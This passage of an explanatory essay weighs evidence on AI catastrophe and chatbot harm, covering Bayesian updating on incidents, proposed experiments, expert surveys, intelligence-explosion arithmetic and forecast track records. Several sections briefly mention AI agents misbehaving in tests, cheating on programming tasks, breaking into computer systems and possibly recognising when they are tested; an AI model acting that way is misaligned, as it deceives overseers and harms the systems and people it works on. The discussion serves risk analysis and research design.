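The harmful act has a 40% probability even if no catastrophe is coming, because a careless company might let it happen. Someone who agrees with Newport might put that figure at 80%, the same as if a catastrophe were coming, and then the act would leave his estimate of the danger at 10%. He and an alignment researcher could read the same records, reason correctly and still disagree about the danger. They would do better to argue about how often carelessness alone leads to such attacks.

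Anyone who would raise their estimate to 18% after a harmful act must also lower it to just under 4% if no such act happens over the same period. Counting every incident as a warning while ignoring periods without one is a mistake.

Counting the same evidence several times is also a mistake. Ten independent acts like the one in the table would raise the probability from 10% to 99%. If all ten had the same cause, such as one company's badly built test, they would be only slightly stronger evidence than a single act. Many of the incidents in 2026 came from OpenAI's tests, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent incidents would be.

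The study moves the estimate furthest because it would rarely miss a real effect. Few studies are that sensitive. If it followed teenagers after one company barred them from its chatbot, and many of them switched to another, it might find no effect half the time even if chatbots do increase suicide. Finding no effect would then lower the probability that they do from 50% to only 36%.

### Weak evidence that people often cite

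Some people who confide in chatbots would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on the suicide rate, so a single such death is very weak evidence that chatbots raise it. A cluster of cases would be better evidence of harm, for example if many previously healthy people developed similar delusions soon after an update to one model, and users of other models didn't.

Company statements are also weak evidence, because a company will say that it takes safety seriously whether its product is safe or dangerous. Admissions against the company's own interests, such as OpenAI's disclosures about its agents, are more informative.

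A warning that AI could kill everyone is easier to believe from someone who gives something up to make it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but much weaker evidence that he is right.

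The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that surviving for a fixed period is different from avoiding extinction altogether. Most people who fear a catastrophe expect it from systems more capable than today's, so they would have expected none so far. An absence of smaller disasters would be stronger evidence, but only if the theory predicts them.

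### Tests of the four claims

Better evidence is available for each of the four claims, or would be if companies released their data.

| Claim | Result that should raise confidence in it | Result that should lower confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm claim | Self-harm falls among teenagers who lose access to chatbots, but not among slightly older people who keep it | A large study finds no difference |
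| Doubt claim | Agents misbehave less as they become more capable | Agents misbehave more as they become more capable |
| Displacement claim | Organisations that begin spending more on catastrophe cut their work on chatbot harm, while similar organisations don't | Budgets and staff for both kinds of work grow together |
| Remedy claim | Teenagers do better in places with restrictions, and methods that reduce sycophancy don't improve agents' behaviour | Restrictions make little difference, and methods that reduce sycophancy also improve agents' behaviour |

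Researchers studying a change in access should count hospital visits for self-harm as well as suicides. Chance typically shifts a yearly count by about its square root, which is 1.4% for 5,000 suicides but about 0.2% for 200,000 hospital visits. The study also needs a comparison group, such as people aged 18 to 20, because other causes of self-harm change from year to year. Even a clear effect would only partly support the harm claim, because researchers would still have to compare it with the damage from other uses of AI.

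Comparing places with and without restrictions tests only half of the remedy claim, because it leaves out what alignment research achieves. Testing the other half requires an experiment on models. Researchers could train one copy of a model to be less sycophantic, leave another copy alone, and give both programming tasks that they can't finish without cheating. If the less sycophantic copy also cheated less, that would support both alignment research and the view that chatbot harm and catastrophic risk are one problem. The researchers would also have to check that this copy still performed well on tasks it could finish without cheating, because a model that does almost nothing would seldom cheat either.

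To learn whether misbehaviour grows with capability, researchers need to give successive models the same tasks, permissions and safeguards. Otherwise a newer model may look worse because its developer gave it more permissions, or better because its developer monitored it more closely. A fall in misbehaviour would be reassuring only if the newer models couldn't recognise the test. The total number of incidents matters as well as the rate. If each agent became ten times less likely to break into a computer system, but companies ran a hundred times as many agents, there would be ten times as many break-ins.

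Budgets are the hardest evidence to interpret. Spending on alignment and on studying chatbot use may both rise because the industry is growing, so a joint rise counts only slightly against the displacement claim. A sudden change is more useful. If a laboratory doubled its work on loss of control, its staff records would show whether the extra people came from teams that studied how customers use its chatbot.

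### What experts expect

Surveys of experts show how informed people weigh the existing evidence, though they can't replace these tests. Since 2016 AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces its newest results, published in September 2026 from answers given in December 2024. The researchers gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% that future AI progress will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median had been 5% a year earlier.

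The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by its panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and members of the public. The panel considered a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

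*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks, in three rounds in late 2025. The experts thought that if society carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The threshold for "catastrophic" was low, and included losses of more than $100 billion.

| Source | Outcome | Experts' estimate |
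|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, with no date given | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of people die in an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Median 62% |
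| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Over a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, for example, by 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

The two 10% figures in the table are barely comparable, because AI Impacts counted a permanent loss of power in which nobody dies, while the Forecasting Research Institute counted a disaster that most people survive.

The estimates for smaller disasters are hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a major event a 62% chance of happening and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which works out to roughly a 15% chance by that year. But 18 independent risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophic outcome. The 18 risks surely overlap, and some, such as inequality, are slow harms rather than events. Even so, experts probably give higher numbers when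 a survey asks about many dangers separately than when it asks about all of them at once.

### Who answers, and what they worry about

AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers, and about 10% responded. Nobody knows what the rest would have answered, but if they had all said 1%, the mean would be about 3% instead of 18%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the previous survey because he thought many of the questions took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to a different complaint, that only a handful of respondents dealt with the extinction questions. It says nearly all of them did, but this doesn't resolve the concern about people who never started the survey.

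The survey may also be biased in the other direction, because it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

The respondents also disagree widely. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of them put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is a slight overstatement. Portfolio reports that 72% wanted more research on AI safety, though they split almost evenly over whether AI should develop faster, slower or at its current pace.

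Critics of alignment research can find support in the same survey. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. It also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These answers are compatible with a 10% chance of catastrophe, since people can worry most about a more likely but less severe harm.

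Experts' worries about false information and manipulation don't show that chatbots are their main concern, because both can spread without anyone confiding in a chatbot. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is more relevant. In it, 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of superforecasters. Most experts still expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive.

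### Whether AI research will speed itself up

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. Evidence about the pace of AI progress therefore bears on the claim that catastrophe is doubtful, even when that evidence doesn't involve AI misbehaviour.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Their co-authors on *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

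Much depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*. Roughly, it is the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and more efficient software means proportionally more AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before:

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before |
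|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long |

Progress keeps accelerating if *r* is above 1, but slows if *r* is below 1, because good ideas become harder to find faster than new researchers arrive. Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

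The need for computing power may well hinder an intelligence explosion. Researchers use it to test their ideas, and if the tests have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. Nobody has established whether the tests have to grow this way. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate.

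Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, what share of research contributions comes from AI, and how fast efficiency is improving. The doubt claim would be stronger if *r* were well below 1, and weaker if *r* were high and cheap, small experiments predicted the results of large ones. Even then, faster progress wouldn't in itself be a catastrophe.

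Forecasts also differ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8 to 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, a measure that includes better software, would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Both forecasts could be right, because a system might be able to build its successor, but not much faster than people do.

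### How earlier forecasts turned out

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. Most of the increase that the median expert expected over more than eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

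AI Impacts' respondents have also brought forward the date by which they give machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest one. A good forecaster shouldn't know in advance which way she will revise her forecast, because if she expects to bring the date forward next year, she should do it now. Three revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that researchers have been slow to react, though different people answered each time.

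The wording of the question changes the answer even more. In the newest survey, the forecast date for when AI could automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for what sounds like nearly the same achievement.

Experts sometimes overestimate AI progress too. Their prediction of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, for example, was a little too high. FutureSearch reports that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates for human-level AI later during 2025, then earlier again at the start of 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. Revising in both directions is a better sign than always revising in one, but it also shows how much a few months of news can change a forecast about a whole technology.

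Being good at forecasting benchmark results doesn't make someone good at predicting catastrophe, which depends on what people do as well as on what machines can do. No forecast of extinction has ever come due in a way that lets anyone score it. According to International Business Times, Hinton said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", and also that nobody knows how to estimate it. His 10% is a sign that he takes the danger seriously, but it can't support a precise calculation. Better experts might not help much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

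The forecast of a smaller disaster will be easier to check. If AI errors in a power grid killed 50 people in 2030, that shouldn't change the panel's minds much, because most of them already expected something like it. The government response would be more informative. Some forecasters who doubt that AI will ever kill a tenth of humanity are relying on early disasters to lead to protective rules, so a deadly accident that led to no such rules would be strong evidence against their view.
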